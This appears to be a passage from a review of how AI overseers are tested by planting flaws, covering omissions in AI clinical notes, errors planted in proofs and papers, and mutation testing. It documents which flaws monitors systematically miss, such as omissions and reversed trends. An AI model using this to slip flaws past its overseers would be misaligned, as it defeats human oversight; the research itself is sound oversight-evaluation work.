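Some flaws are omissions, which leave no wrong passage for an overseer to point to. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied these in the notes that AI systems write from conversations between doctors and patients. They made 500 pairs of notes, each with one altered note. The altered note lacked a fact established in the conversation in 298 pairs, and had added or changed content in the other 202. The overseer saw the conversation and one note at a time.

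Fox and colleagues measure how often an overseer gives the altered note a lower score than the note it was made from, counting a tie as half. Random scoring would give 0.5. Across eight simple overseer designs, the results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or changed content and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

For a single yes-or-no verdict, this score equals 0.5 plus half of paired discrimination, so it can be converted to the scale used above. One overseer was told to check that the note was both accurate and complete. It scored 0.79 on added or changed content and 0.54 on omissions, which correspond to paired discriminations of about 0.58 and 0.08. It flagged 40% of the notes with an omission and 32% of the complete ones.

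Asking several times, rewording the instructions and having a program search for better instructions helped little. Fox and colleagues got better results by having a model first list the facts established in the conversation, then check separately whether each one was in the note. In one comparison, an ordinary overseer scored 0.57 on omissions, and giving it a list of facts raised this only to 0.63. Requiring a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79.

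Even so, the improved methods missed most omissions. One method, which flagged a note whenever a critical fact was absent, caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete notes. Another, which put the whole procedure into one long prompt, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. In 57 cases, the omitted fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. The first method caught none of these and the second caught 4. It's debatable whether these notes are flawed, but the fact was usually under a different heading, where a doctor might not look for it.

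These rates also changed on notes from commercial products. The two methods flagged 52% and 85% of the notes with a confirmed omission, but also 22% and 44% of the notes in which a panel of models hadn't confirmed any flaw. Some of the notes in this second group probably had real omissions that the panel missed or didn't count.

*Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference in an easier setting, where the overseer could compare the altered report with the original. GPT-4.1 altered each report by planting one to three false findings or removing one to three true ones. The overseers found most of the false findings but undercounted the missing ones when there was more than one. With GPT-4.1 mini as the overseer, the rank correlation between the number of flaws planted and the number reported was 0.87 to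 0.91 for false findings and 0.74 to 0.75 for missing ones. Overseers may have undercounted partly because they grouped two missing findings into one complaint. An expert who read 100 of the altered reports found six implausible.

People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients and caught omissions about as often as other errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. Models can also catch some kinds of omission. Mohammadi's step-checking overseer caught all 50 skipped eligibility checks, perhaps because its instructions listed the check as a required step. A written procedure gives the overseer a list to check against, like the list of facts from a conversation.

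### Where the correct parents came from

Mohammadi and Ghafouri both needed parent records they knew were correct. Mohammadi's came from the script. Ghafouri had two agents make 1,260 attempts and kept a record only if it passed both the benchmark's grader, which had reference answers, and the stricter checker. The grader alone rejected more than half of the attempts. For tasks without a suitable agent run, Ghafouri wrote a script from the reference solution. These scripts produced 32 of the 34 parent records with a medication order.

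Fox and colleagues checked 98 notes written by clinicians against the conversations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. They had to repair the notes before they could use them as the originals in which to plant flaws.

These tests all depended on a procedure, a reference solution or a transcript that determined what a correct record should contain. Nothing comparable exists when an agent works on an unsolved problem, such as an open research question. A researcher can still delete a step from the record and see whether the overseer objects, but may not know whether the work needed that step.

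## Errors planted in proofs, papers and experiment reports

It is often easier to tell whether an edit breaks a proof than whether it spoils an agent's record or a scientific paper, because a reader can confirm that a proof step is invalid by reading a few lines.

### A dropped condition and a swapped quantifier

*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) plants errors in real proofs by having a model change one mathematical property in a single line, for example from "closed interval" to "open interval". A short proof shows how much can depend on such a change. Suppose *f* is a continuous function (roughly, its graph has no jumps) and is positive at every point of the closed interval from 0 to 1, which includes both endpoints. The claim is that *f* never falls below some positive number *c* on this interval.

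1. A continuous function on a closed interval has a smallest value there.
2. Let *c* be the smallest value of *f*.
3. Because *f* equals *c* at some point and is positive at every point, *c* is positive.
4. So *f*(*x*) is at least *c* for every *x* in the interval.

If a researcher changes "closed" to "open" throughout, the interval loses its endpoints and the first step becomes false. For example, the function *f*(*x*) = *x* is positive everywhere between 0 and 1 but gets as close to 0 as you like, so it has no smallest value. The claim also becomes false, and an overseer could discover this by trying a few functions, without finding the faulty step.

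Another way to break the proof is to swap its quantifiers, the phrases "for every" and "there is". The researcher leaves the claim alone and replaces the argument with this one:

1. Since *f*(*x*) is positive for every *x*, for every *x* there is a positive *c* such that *f*(*x*) is at least *c*.
2. So there is a positive *c* such that *f*(*x*) is at least *c* for every *x*.

In the first line, each *x* can have its own *c*. The second line requires a single *c* that works for every *x*, which does not follow from the first. But the claim is still true, so an overseer that remembers the theorem or looks for counterexamples will find nothing wrong. The best clue is that the argument never uses the continuity of *f* or the endpoints of the interval.

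Both flaws are easy to spot in a proof of a few lines. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, models became much worse at detecting a single changed property as proofs got longer, though the paper warns that its data can be noisy.

### Worked solutions in FindTheFlaws

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, put together five collections of long answers to difficult questions. Some answers are sound and some are flawed, and experts recorded what is wrong with the flawed ones. Three of the collections contain planted flaws:

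- **Modified TheoremQA** has worked solutions in mathematics, science, engineering and finance. GPT-4 planted an error in each solution, and the researchers reviewed and revised the results. They began with 187 expert-written solutions and kept 95, after dropping those where the original was wrong or too brief to check, or where the model's error was not a reasonable one.
- **GPQA Diamond Plus** has solutions to hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics. GPT-4 drafted misleading solutions, and 20 experts, 17 of them with PhDs, tried to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with internet access. They changed 165 of the 198 drafts.
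- **Python650** has solutions to programming problems. GPT-4 planted the bugs, tests confirmed them, and the researchers kept only bugs that GPT-4 then failed to notice. Two programmers judged each program, and a computer science lecturer settled the 32 disputed cases.

The other two collections contain errors that models made themselves. Adversarial MedQA has GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions, chosen so that about 80% were wrong. Two clinicians reviewed each answer without seeing the official one and spent a median of 29 minutes on it. In 97 of 319 cases neither clinician arrived at the official answer, so the researchers set those cases aside.

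The last collection, CELS, covers law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. The researchers asked models to argue for both possible answers to each question, so every argument for a wrong answer had to contain an error. These errors are therefore not quite natural flaws. At least two experts reviewed every sentence, and they often disagreed. In the surgery arguments, both reviewers objected to 598 sentences, and only one objected to another 479.

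For the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues tested eight models. The table gives the share of flawed items in which the best model identified the same error as the experts, which is a detection rate under a strict rule:

| Material | Origin of the errors | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | Planted | 87% | – |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Planted | 69% | – |
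| Adversarial MedQA | Model's own | 80% | 34% |
| CELS, surgery | Model's own, on assigned sides | 82% | 85% |
| CELS, Lojban | Model's own, on assigned sides | 87% | 87% |
| Explanations of Python650 programs | Model's own, some on assigned sides | 77% | 60% |

The planted rows are hard to compare with the others because they differ in subject and in how the researchers chose the questions. The human figures are also rough, because the medicine figure comes from one clinician and the surgery figure is a majority vote of three clinicians on only 39 flawed sentences.

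The 69% for GPQA Diamond Plus looks low partly because people can disagree about which error comes first. Recchia and colleagues gave o3, an OpenAI model, both the correct and the flawed solution and asked it to describe the first error in the flawed one. Even then, it agreed with the experts in only 79% of cases on GPQA Diamond Plus and 91% on Modified TheoremQA. The best models were therefore closer to the highest realistic score than the raw percentages suggest.

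Some models were much better at recognizing a flawed solution than at identifying the flaw. On GPQA Diamond Plus, GPT-4o distinguished sound solutions from flawed ones about as well as Claude Opus 4 did, but identified fewer of the errors. Mahmud found a similar gap with circuit designs.

Models had the most trouble with faulty reasoning that leads to a correct conclusion. Recchia and colleagues picked out explanations that gave the right verdict on a Python program but misdescribed what was wrong or right about it. The best model identified the problem in 40% of them, and programmers in 26%. The proof with the swapped quantifiers has the same kind of flaw.

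### Errors in single steps

In some tests, an overseer judges each step of a solution. Researchers built these tests mostly for process reward models, which score each step, usually so that another model can learn from the scores.

*PRMBench* (2025) has 6,216 problems and labels for 83,456 steps. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) traces PRMBench's material to PRM800K, a large collection of model-written steps that people had labeled as right or wrong. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) lists PRMBench's nine categories of error, which include circular logic, contradictions between steps, missing prerequisites (like the dropped condition in the proof about *f*) and steps that look right but aren't. Another category is redundancy, which makes a solution longer without making it wrong, so it's debatable whether an overseer that doesn't flag a redundant step has missed a flaw.

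*PRMBench* averages two F1 scores, one for spotting wrong steps and one for recognizing correct ones. *MedPRMBench* (2026) uses the same score for medical reasoning. The leading commercial models averaged 64.5% on solutions with redundant steps, 67.0% on those with deceptive steps and 74.6% in the easiest category. A solution can belong to several categories, so these figures aren't detection rates for each kind of error.

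ProcessBench, which Chen and colleagues used to test their critic, contains natural errors in solutions to problems ranging from school mathematics to olympiads. The benchmark's main score, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains, is the harmonic mean of two rates: how often the overseer finds the first wrong step in a flawed solution, and how often it accepts a sound one. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower rate, so rates of 90% and 50% give a score of 64%, and an overseer that objects to every solution scores zero.

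Models often make a small slip early in a long proof and a much worse mistake later. A test that scores only the first wrong step gives no credit for finding the later mistake that invalidates the proof.

### Complete proofs

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, avoided this problem by having experts annotate whole proofs and separate fatal errors from those a small correction would fix. Their test for overseers, VerifierBench, has 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. The errors are natural but not typical, because the researchers favored proofs on which a checking model kept changing its verdict.

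An overseer has to accept or reject each proof and explain why. A second model compares the explanation with the experts' notes, and it agreed with people's own comparisons 96.7% of the time. Four of the 11 systems tested show how much their standards differed:

| Overseer | Valid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 21% | 73% | 55% |
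| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22% | 71% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 49% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 38% | 35% |

GPT-5.5 rejected almost twice as many invalid proofs as Claude Opus 4.8, but about a quarter of those rejections gave a wrong or incomplete reason. It also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for instance by treating a conventional omission as a gap. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected few valid proofs but accepted most of the invalid ones. When it did reject an invalid proof, it nearly always gave a good reason.

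Of the 112 invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted, 66% had errors of reasoning, such as unjustified leaps, and 22% had errors of structure, such as an incomplete argument. These percentages depend partly on how common each type of error was, so they aren't miss rates. But GPT-5.5 made relatively few such errors in its own proofs and overlooked many in other models' proofs. On a smaller set of 31 problems, systems that were better at writing proofs tended to reject more invalid ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78 across all 11 systems. Overseers may therefore get better at catching errors as models get better at mathematics, although GPT-5.5's false alarms suggest that overseers could also reject more valid proofs.

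Checking a proof several times can catch more errors. Kong and colleagues trained their own verifier and had it read each proof eight times, accepting the proof only if it passed every time. On 94 proofs held out from training, this raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77% to 85% and lowered the share of valid proofs accepted from 81% to 79%.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in complete proofs, using model solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They picked a target grade from 0 to 7 and inserted errors that would lower the score to that grade under the marking scheme. This produced 48 flawed proofs, which two annotators graded.

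Overseers then graded the same proofs. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It penalizes large differences more than small ones. The two annotators' agreement with each other was 0.76. No model's agreement with the annotators reached 0.70, even when the model was given a correct solution and the marking scheme. Without them, the best score was 0.53. Grading without these aids is closer to checking work that nobody can grade.

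Three of the four models that the researchers examined most closely gave between one and just over two points too many on average. The planted errors were the main reason to deduct points, so those models presumably missed some of the errors or deducted too few points for them. These averages aren't detection rates, since a model can detect an error and still deduct the wrong number of points.

Ospanov and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 plant errors in proofs, criticize the result and revise it. Models' grades agreed better with the answer key on these proofs than on the hand-altered ones, by 0.07 on average. This suggests that the errors people planted were harder to grade, but with only 48 proofs in each set, the difference could also be chance.

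Natural errors in research mathematics are scarcer. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) collects 24 errors that mathematicians found while refereeing 16 AI-written proofs of research problems. Three of the 16 proofs were correct. An overseer gets credit only for explaining the error correctly. Twenty-four errors are too few to measure a detection rate precisely.

### Manuscripts sent to journal reviewers

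Medical journals planted errors to test human reviewers long before anyone tried it on models. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that the British Medical Journal had already accepted, then sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses each. Whether reviewers knew who the authors were or had to sign their reports made no significant difference. One group did not know they were in a study.

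In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues used an invented manuscript about a migraine drug, with 10 major and 13 minor errors. Reviewers for the Annals of Emergency Medicine returned 203 reviews. Those who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors on average, those who asked for revisions found 30%, and the 15 who recommended acceptance found 17%. About two thirds of all reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

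*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) tested 607 BMJ reviewers on three papers, each with nine major and five minor planted errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some of the reviewers after the first paper had only a small effect.

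In all three experiments, human reviewers caught between a quarter and a third of the serious planted errors. This probably understates what they could catch, because a journal asks reviewers for an opinion on a paper, not a complete list of its errors. A reviewer who has found two reasons to reject a paper may not write down a third. The experiments also didn't include unaltered versions of the papers, so they give no false-alarm rate.

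### Models as reviewers of papers

Liu and Shah (2023), in *ReviewerGPT?*, wrote 13 short computer science papers with one deliberate error in each, and GPT-4 found 7 of the errors. The Wilson interval for 7 out of 13 runs from 29% to 77%, so the test is too small to show whether GPT-4 was better or worse than the journal reviewers. GPT-4 did poorly when the researchers asked it to review a paper and better when they asked it to look for errors, a more useful finding that *FLAWS* also highlights.

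*FLAWS* is much larger, with 713 altered papers, and it asks models directly for the passages most likely to contain an error. The table shows how often a model's top three or top ten passages included the planted one:

| Model | Found in top 3 | Found in top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
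| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

Even with the best of these models, a person would have to check up to ten passages per paper for a 39% chance of reaching the planted error. The models' ranking also depends on how many passages are allowed. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked above Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three passages but came last with ten.

The difficulty filter probably lowered Gemini's score, because Gemini 2.5 Pro planted 448 of the 713 errors and the filter had removed those that a fresh copy of it found. GPT 5 was at the same disadvantage on the other 265 and still scored highest. The filter may also partly explain why these rates are well below the best rate in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, though that experiment used different errors and a newer system.

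*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) examines which kinds of error models catch when they write ordinary reviews. It uses 145 errors planted in 55 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. The researchers counted an error only if something else in the paper contradicted it, so a careful reader could have caught it. A model was credited with a catch only if its review identified both where the error was and what was wrong.

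The two reviewing models, Pixtral-Large and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, caught 12.1% of the errors. A sentence telling them to cross-check the paper's numbers, figures and references raised this to 22.2%. Both are older open-weight models, so these rates say little about the best reviewers of late 2026. The differences between types of error are more interesting. These are the rates for ordinary reviews of the text without its figures:

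| Planted error | Pixtral-Large | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| A statistical claim that contradicts itself | 67% | 28% |
| A number in the abstract or introduction that contradicts the results | 36% | 1% |
| A trend stated in the wrong direction | 0% | 0% |

One error of the first type is a sentence that describes an improvement as significant but gives a *p*-value of 0.08, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. A reviewer can catch this from that sentence alone, but has to compare passages that may be many pages apart to catch a wrong number or a reversed trend. This may be why both models did worse on those errors.

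Pixtral-Large's lead is hard to interpret because the model also proposed the planted errors and judged which ones the reviews had caught. It might detect its own errors more easily, or score its own reviews too high. A researcher who rechecked 63 of its judgments agreed with 92% of them, so the judging is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

Giving the models the papers' figures made them catch fewer errors and score the papers higher. Neither model reliably caught errors by checking them against the figures they contradicted. Half of the reviews the models wrote without seeing the figures described them anyway, so a comment on a figure is poor evidence that the overseer looked at it.

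*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* presents SPOT, a collection of 91 natural errors in 83 published papers. All were serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction, and the researchers checked them with the papers' authors and with annotators. None of the models tested scored above about 21%. The test dates from 2025, so the low scores may be due as much to the weakness of the models at the time as to the difficulty of the errors.

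### Experiment designs and scores near the ceiling

An experiment can have a serious flaw even if every number in its report is right. It might have a confound, meaning that something other than the cause under study could explain the result, or data leakage, which inflates scores. Wu and colleagues suspected leakage in some of their projects. Such flaws are easy to plant by adding or changing a sentence in the experiment's description. For instance, someone could add that a rival method will use a much smaller neural network, supposedly to keep the comparison fair. The smaller network would make the new method look better than it is.

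In an online test from spring 2026, models read descriptions of 59 machine-learning experiments with planted flaws of this sort, then listed the flaws they found and sorted them by severity. A planted flaw counted as caught if another model found it among those listed as critical or notable. Detection rates ranged from 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 97% for GPT-5.4.

These rates are far higher than those for papers, but they are better evidence of a ceiling effect than of models' ability to review experiments. The descriptions were much shorter than papers, and the models could list any number of flaws without a penalty for false alarms.

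A ceiling effect occurs when a test is so easy that most overseers score near the maximum, so it can't rank them well. With 59 experiments, the Wilson intervals are about 88% to 99% for the highest score and 75% to 93% for the lowest, so even these two overlap. The order at the top could have changed if the researchers had left out one of two pairs of experiments. GPT-5.4 reviewed every experiment six times and missed the flaw nine times, and seven of those misses came from two experiments adapted from the same paper. Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 96%, caught the flaws in those two every time. It always missed the flaws in two others, which GPT-5.4 always caught.

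For the same reason, such a test can't show whether a change to an overseer helps. If a model already catches 97% of the planted flaws, giving it an assistant, better instructions or a second reading can raise that rate by at most three percentage points. The same change might make a large difference on harder flaws.

Overseers that score near the ceiling can also differ greatly in how many flaws they let through. One that misses 4% of flaws lets through four times as many as one that misses 1%. On a test with 59 independent flaws, the worse overseer still has a 9% chance of a perfect score, and the better one has a 45% chance of missing at least one flaw. By the usual calculation, a researcher would need about 420 flaws for each overseer to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

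When scores are close to 100%, invalid planted flaws can also affect them more than the overseer's mistakes do. If 3% of the planted flaws in a test are harmless edits, an overseer that scores 97% may have made no mistakes, and one that scores 99% must have objected to some harmless edits. A researcher can check for invalid flaws by having experts recheck the planted flaws that the best overseers miss, which takes little time because there are so few.

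A test can also be too hard to be informative. Both reviewing models missed every reversed trend, so that part of the test can't show which is closer to catching one. Planting flaws over a range of difficulty helps with both problems. It also lets researchers keep using a test as overseers improve, because they can leave the flaws that every overseer catches out of the comparison and add harder ones.

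## Mutation testing in software

Software engineers have planted flaws in programs since the 1970s, mainly to find out how good their tests are. A test runs part of a program on a chosen input and checks the result. Mutation testing measures a collection of tests, called a test suite, by how many of the planted flaws it catches. Researchers have also spent decades checking whether suites that catch planted flaws catch natural ones too, a question that also applies to flaws planted in AI work.

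The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the tests on the original program and make sure that they all pass.
2. Have a tool make many copies of the program, each with one small change. The tool follows fixed rules called mutation operators, such as swapping `+` for `-`, changing a constant, negating a condition or deleting a statement.
3. Run the tests on every copy. The copies are called mutants.
4. Count the mutants on which at least one test fails. In testers' jargon, the tests have killed these mutants, and the others have survived.

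Mills planted errors to estimate how many natural ones remained. Mutation testers usually want to know what their tests overlook, and each surviving mutant may point to something that no test checks.

### A function and three mutants

This function returns the smaller of two whole numbers:

```python
def smaller(a, b):
    if a < b:
        return a
    return b
```

Suppose the suite has a single test, which checks that `smaller(2, 1)` returns 1. The original passes. Three possible mutants, much like those in *Lecture 2* of a university course on software engineering, behave as follows:

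| Change | Result for 2 and 1 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| `a < b` becomes `a > b` | 2 | Killed |
| The `if` statement disappears, leaving only `return b` | 1 | Survives |
| `a < b` becomes `a <= b` | 1 | Survives |

The second mutant survives because the suite has no test in which the first number is smaller. A tester who notices this can add a test that `smaller(1, 2)` returns 1. The mutant returns 2, so the new test kills it.

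No test can kill the third mutant. It differs from the original only when the two numbers are equal, and then both versions return the same value. This is an equivalent mutant, like the change from `window < 1` to `window <= 0` in the moving-average function.

The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill, leaving out the equivalent ones. If a tool makes *M* mutants, of which *E* are equivalent, and the tests kill *K*, the score is

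*K* / (*M* − *E*)

With one test, the suite for `smaller` scores 1/2, and with both tests it scores 2/2. A tester who didn't recognize the equivalent mutant would calculate 1/3 and 2/3, and might waste time looking for a test to kill it.

Equivalent mutants make up a larger share of the survivors as tests improve. Suppose 50 of 1,000 mutants are equivalent. If the tests kill 900, half of the 100 survivors are equivalent. If better tests kill 940, 50 of the 60 survivors are equivalent, so a tester who reads through them will mostly find nothing wrong.

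No general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike, so someone has to inspect the surviving mutants or make a simplifying assumption. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, ran thousands of tests and treated every mutant that survived them all as equivalent. This assumption is practical, but it gives the full collection of tests a perfect score by definition. Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, studied whether language models can identify equivalent mutants.

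### Competent programmers and coupled faults

Why should anyone care whether tests notice a swapped comparison? The usual answer relies on two assumptions from the group that developed mutation testing.

The first is the competent programmer hypothesis. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues assumed that the program's author was competent and had "a good understanding of the task to be performed". If a program by such an author is wrong, it should at least be close to a correct one.

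The second assumption is the coupling effect. *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) proposed that tests which uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones. If both assumptions hold, a tester can plant one small change at a time and still learn something about bugs that involve several changes.

Some direct evidence supports coupling. Andrews and colleagues cite experiments by the software researcher Jeff Offutt, in which tests that caught simple faults also caught complex faults made by combining them. But natural bugs may not be random combinations of small changes. Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014), in *Mutations*, point out that tests might catch 90% of such combinations while natural bugs fall mostly in the other 10%.

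The competent programmer hypothesis has weaker support, at least if "close" means close in the program's text. Gopinath and colleagues collected changes from more than 5,000 open-source projects in C, Java, Python and Haskell, and used a classifier to identify bug fixes. They counted the tokens in each change (names, numbers, operators and other basic units of code). A typical fix changed three or four tokens, whereas most mutation operators change one. Even among small fixes confined to one place, fewer than 1% in each language only replaced one binary operator with another, as the first mutant of `smaller` does.

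The classifier was right only about 79% of the time, although fixes that the researchers sorted by hand led to the same conclusion. A change of three or four tokens is still small in a large program. But the study does rule out the idea that natural bugs generally look like standard mutants.

Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge that mutants could look nothing like natural bugs and still be useful, provided that tests which kill mutants also catch natural bugs. *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults* makes a related criticism of newer tools for planting bugs. Their developers often judge realism by how closely the planted code resembles a real bug, which doesn't show whether the two behave alike when the tests run.

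### Comparing mutants with natural bugs

Andrews and colleagues compared detection rates for mutants and real faults in Space, a program of about 5,900 lines developed at the European Space Agency. They had 38 real faults that people had corrected during testing and use. They ran 5,000 randomly drawn suites of 100 tests each on the mutants and on the versions with real faults. On average, a suite caught 75% of the mutants and 77% of the real faults.

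This is a very close match, but it comes from one program. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) report in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* that Namin and Kakarla later studied the same program with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation. The averages also hide large differences between suites. Detection rates ranged from 65% to 82% for mutants and from 53% to 97% for real faults, so for some suites the two rates must have differed by at least 12 points.

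Andrews and colleagues also examined seven small programs in which engineers had planted faults by hand. In these programs, the suites' average detection rate was 22 percentage points lower for the handmade faults than for the mutants. Much of this gap could come from how the faults were selected, rather than from people writing harder bugs than tools do. The collection's creators had discarded 38% of their candidate faults because too many tests caught them, and another 18% because they were too hard to catch. The difficulty filter in *FLAWS* could have a similar effect on the errors that pass it.

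Just and colleagues studied 357 bugs that developers had found and fixed in five Java programs. For each bug, they compared the test suite with and without a test that exposed the bug. They counted the bug as coupled to a mutant if adding that test also killed a mutant that the other tests had missed. They found that 73% of the bugs were coupled to at least one mutant.

The 73% means that, for 73% of the bugs, the test that exposed the bug also killed additional mutants. It does not mean that tests that kill every mutant would catch 73% of natural bugs. Sometimes the test killed more mutants simply because it ran code no earlier test had reached. Such a test will usually kill mutants in that code, whether or not they resemble the bug. Tests that reached new code killed 28 additional mutants on average, while those that didn't killed only 2 on average, and 40% of them killed none.

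The researchers then read through the 95 bugs that were not coupled to any mutant. They thought better mutation operators, such as one that swaps two arguments of a function, could produce mutants coupled to 32 of these. They saw no suitable operator for the other 63. In 37 of those, the programmer had used a wrong or oversimplified algorithm. Others involved the limits of computer arithmetic. For example, one program checked whether `u * v` was zero when it should have checked `u` and `v` separately, because the computed product of two nonzero numbers can come out as zero.

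The rounding fault in the moving-average function probably belongs in this last group. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) similarly warns that, in numerical code, standard mutation operators may produce too many simple arithmetic and logic bugs and too few faulty algorithms or data structures.

### The size of the test suite

Just and colleagues also generated about 35,000 test suites automatically. Suites with higher mutation scores were more likely to detect the real bugs. This correlation was usually moderate or strong, and it was stronger than the correlation between bug detection and coverage, the share of the code that the tests run.

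In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) suspected that much of this correlation came from the number of tests. A larger suite has more chances to kill mutants and to find bugs, so the two could rise together even if they were otherwise unrelated.

Suppose each test has a 10% chance of killing a particular mutant and, independently, a 5% chance of exposing a particular bug. A suite of 10 tests kills the mutant 65% of the time and exposes the bug 40% of the time. With 50 tests, those figures rise to 99% and 92%. A comparison of small suites with large ones would therefore show a strong relationship between killing the mutant and exposing the bug, even though there would be none among suites of the same size.

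Papadakis and colleagues measured how well mutation scores correlate with bug detection, using 231 bugs in Java programs and 68 in C programs. When test suites varied in size, most correlations were between 0.35 and 0.75. Among suites of the same size, they fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20.

A very high mutation score is still a good sign that a suite will detect bugs, even though differences among ordinary scores mean little. Papadakis and colleagues also compared suites whose mutation scores were in the top 10% to randomly chosen suites of the same size. The difference in detection was statistically significant for 138 of the Java bugs and 59 of the C bugs. Among those bugs, the top suites were on average 11 percentage points more likely to detect the Java ones and 46 points more likely to detect the C ones.

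This seems to be because only a few mutants matter for any given bug. For half of the bugs, at least one mutant behaved almost identically to the bug, meaning nearly the same tests caught both. But only about 1% of all mutants behaved even moderately like the bug in question. The score averages these informative mutants with many irrelevant ones.

In experiments on overseers, a plausible counterpart to suite size is how much the overseer writes or how long it spends. CriticGPT's longer critiques caught more planted bugs and also reported more false ones. If researchers compare a brief overseer with a long-winded one, detection rates for planted and natural flaws may rise together just because one overseer raises more objections. Comparing overseers that have the same time and number of flags would be more informative.

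### Synthetic bugs in fuzzing

A similar dispute arose over fuzzers, which try to crash a program by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. Fuzzer developers want to compare their tools on known bugs, but naturally occurring ones are scarce and laborious to collect.

LAVA, a tool from 2016, plants bugs automatically. It looks for parts of the input that the program has read but barely uses, then adds code that corrupts the program's memory when one of those parts contains a particular value. Since LAVA chooses the value, the researcher has an input that triggers each bug and can confirm that the bug is real.

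Critics objected that natural memory errors seldom depend on a single comparison with one rare value. A fuzzer that can work out which value a comparison needs may find nearly all of the planted bugs without being much better at finding natural ones. CriticGPT similarly adapted to the way people planted flaws, learning to leave out types of error that contractors rarely planted.

Another approach is to plant a broader range of bugs, so that no single trigger mechanism dominates. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) does this by applying mutation testing to fuzzers. But standard mutants have their own biases, as the Java bugs without a coupled mutant show.

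### Mutants written by models

Language models can plant bugs that fixed rules would not produce. In *On the Use of Large Language Models in Mutation Testing*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave models examples of real bugs, asked them to write mutants of Java code, and compared the results with 851 real bugs. Mutants written by GPT-4o led to the detection of 93% of the real bugs, versus 74% for the best older tool.

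But language models produce more unusable mutants. Only 76% of GPT-4o's mutants compiled, compared with 98% for Major, a rule-based tool. About 1.2% of GPT-4o's mutants were equivalent to the original program, twice Major's share.

Detection rates can depend heavily on how the mutants are made. In *SWE-Mutation* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), test suites written by seven language models caught an average of 71% of conventional mutants, but only 40% of mutants written by AI agents. Sun and colleagues describe the agents' mutants as more realistic. The lower rate alone can't show that, because a mutant can be hard to catch without resembling a mistake a programmer or a model would make.

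*Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) prompts models to write mutants that pass the existing tests but fail a stronger, hidden set. Successful mutants are good for finding out what tests to add. The existing tests catch none of them by design, so that catch rate can't be used to estimate how many natural bugs those tests would catch.

Companies mostly use mutants in this first way, to improve tests. Google's mutation system shows developers at most one mutant per line of code, because checking every mutant would take too many resources and nobody could act on all the ones the tests missed. According to *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), which draws on almost 15 million mutants, developers treat the mutants as hints for improving their code and tests. Some write stronger tests before they see any mutants, because they expect the system to show them some.

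*Test vs Mutant* (2026) cites work at Meta by Mark Harman and colleagues, who used mutants written by language models to generate new tests. In *Test vs Mutant*, two models alternate, one writing tests to catch the mutants and the other writing mutants to get past the tests.

### Differences between a test suite and an overseer

A test suite is much easier to measure than an overseer. Apart from the occasional unreliable test, it gives the same verdict on the same program every time. Just and colleagues ran suites on about 230,000 mutants, which tested the last mutant the same way as the first. A person who reviewed even a few hundred would get tired, learn what the planted bugs tend to look like and sometimes guess. A model doesn't tire, but it can also guess, and it may give different verdicts on the same work.

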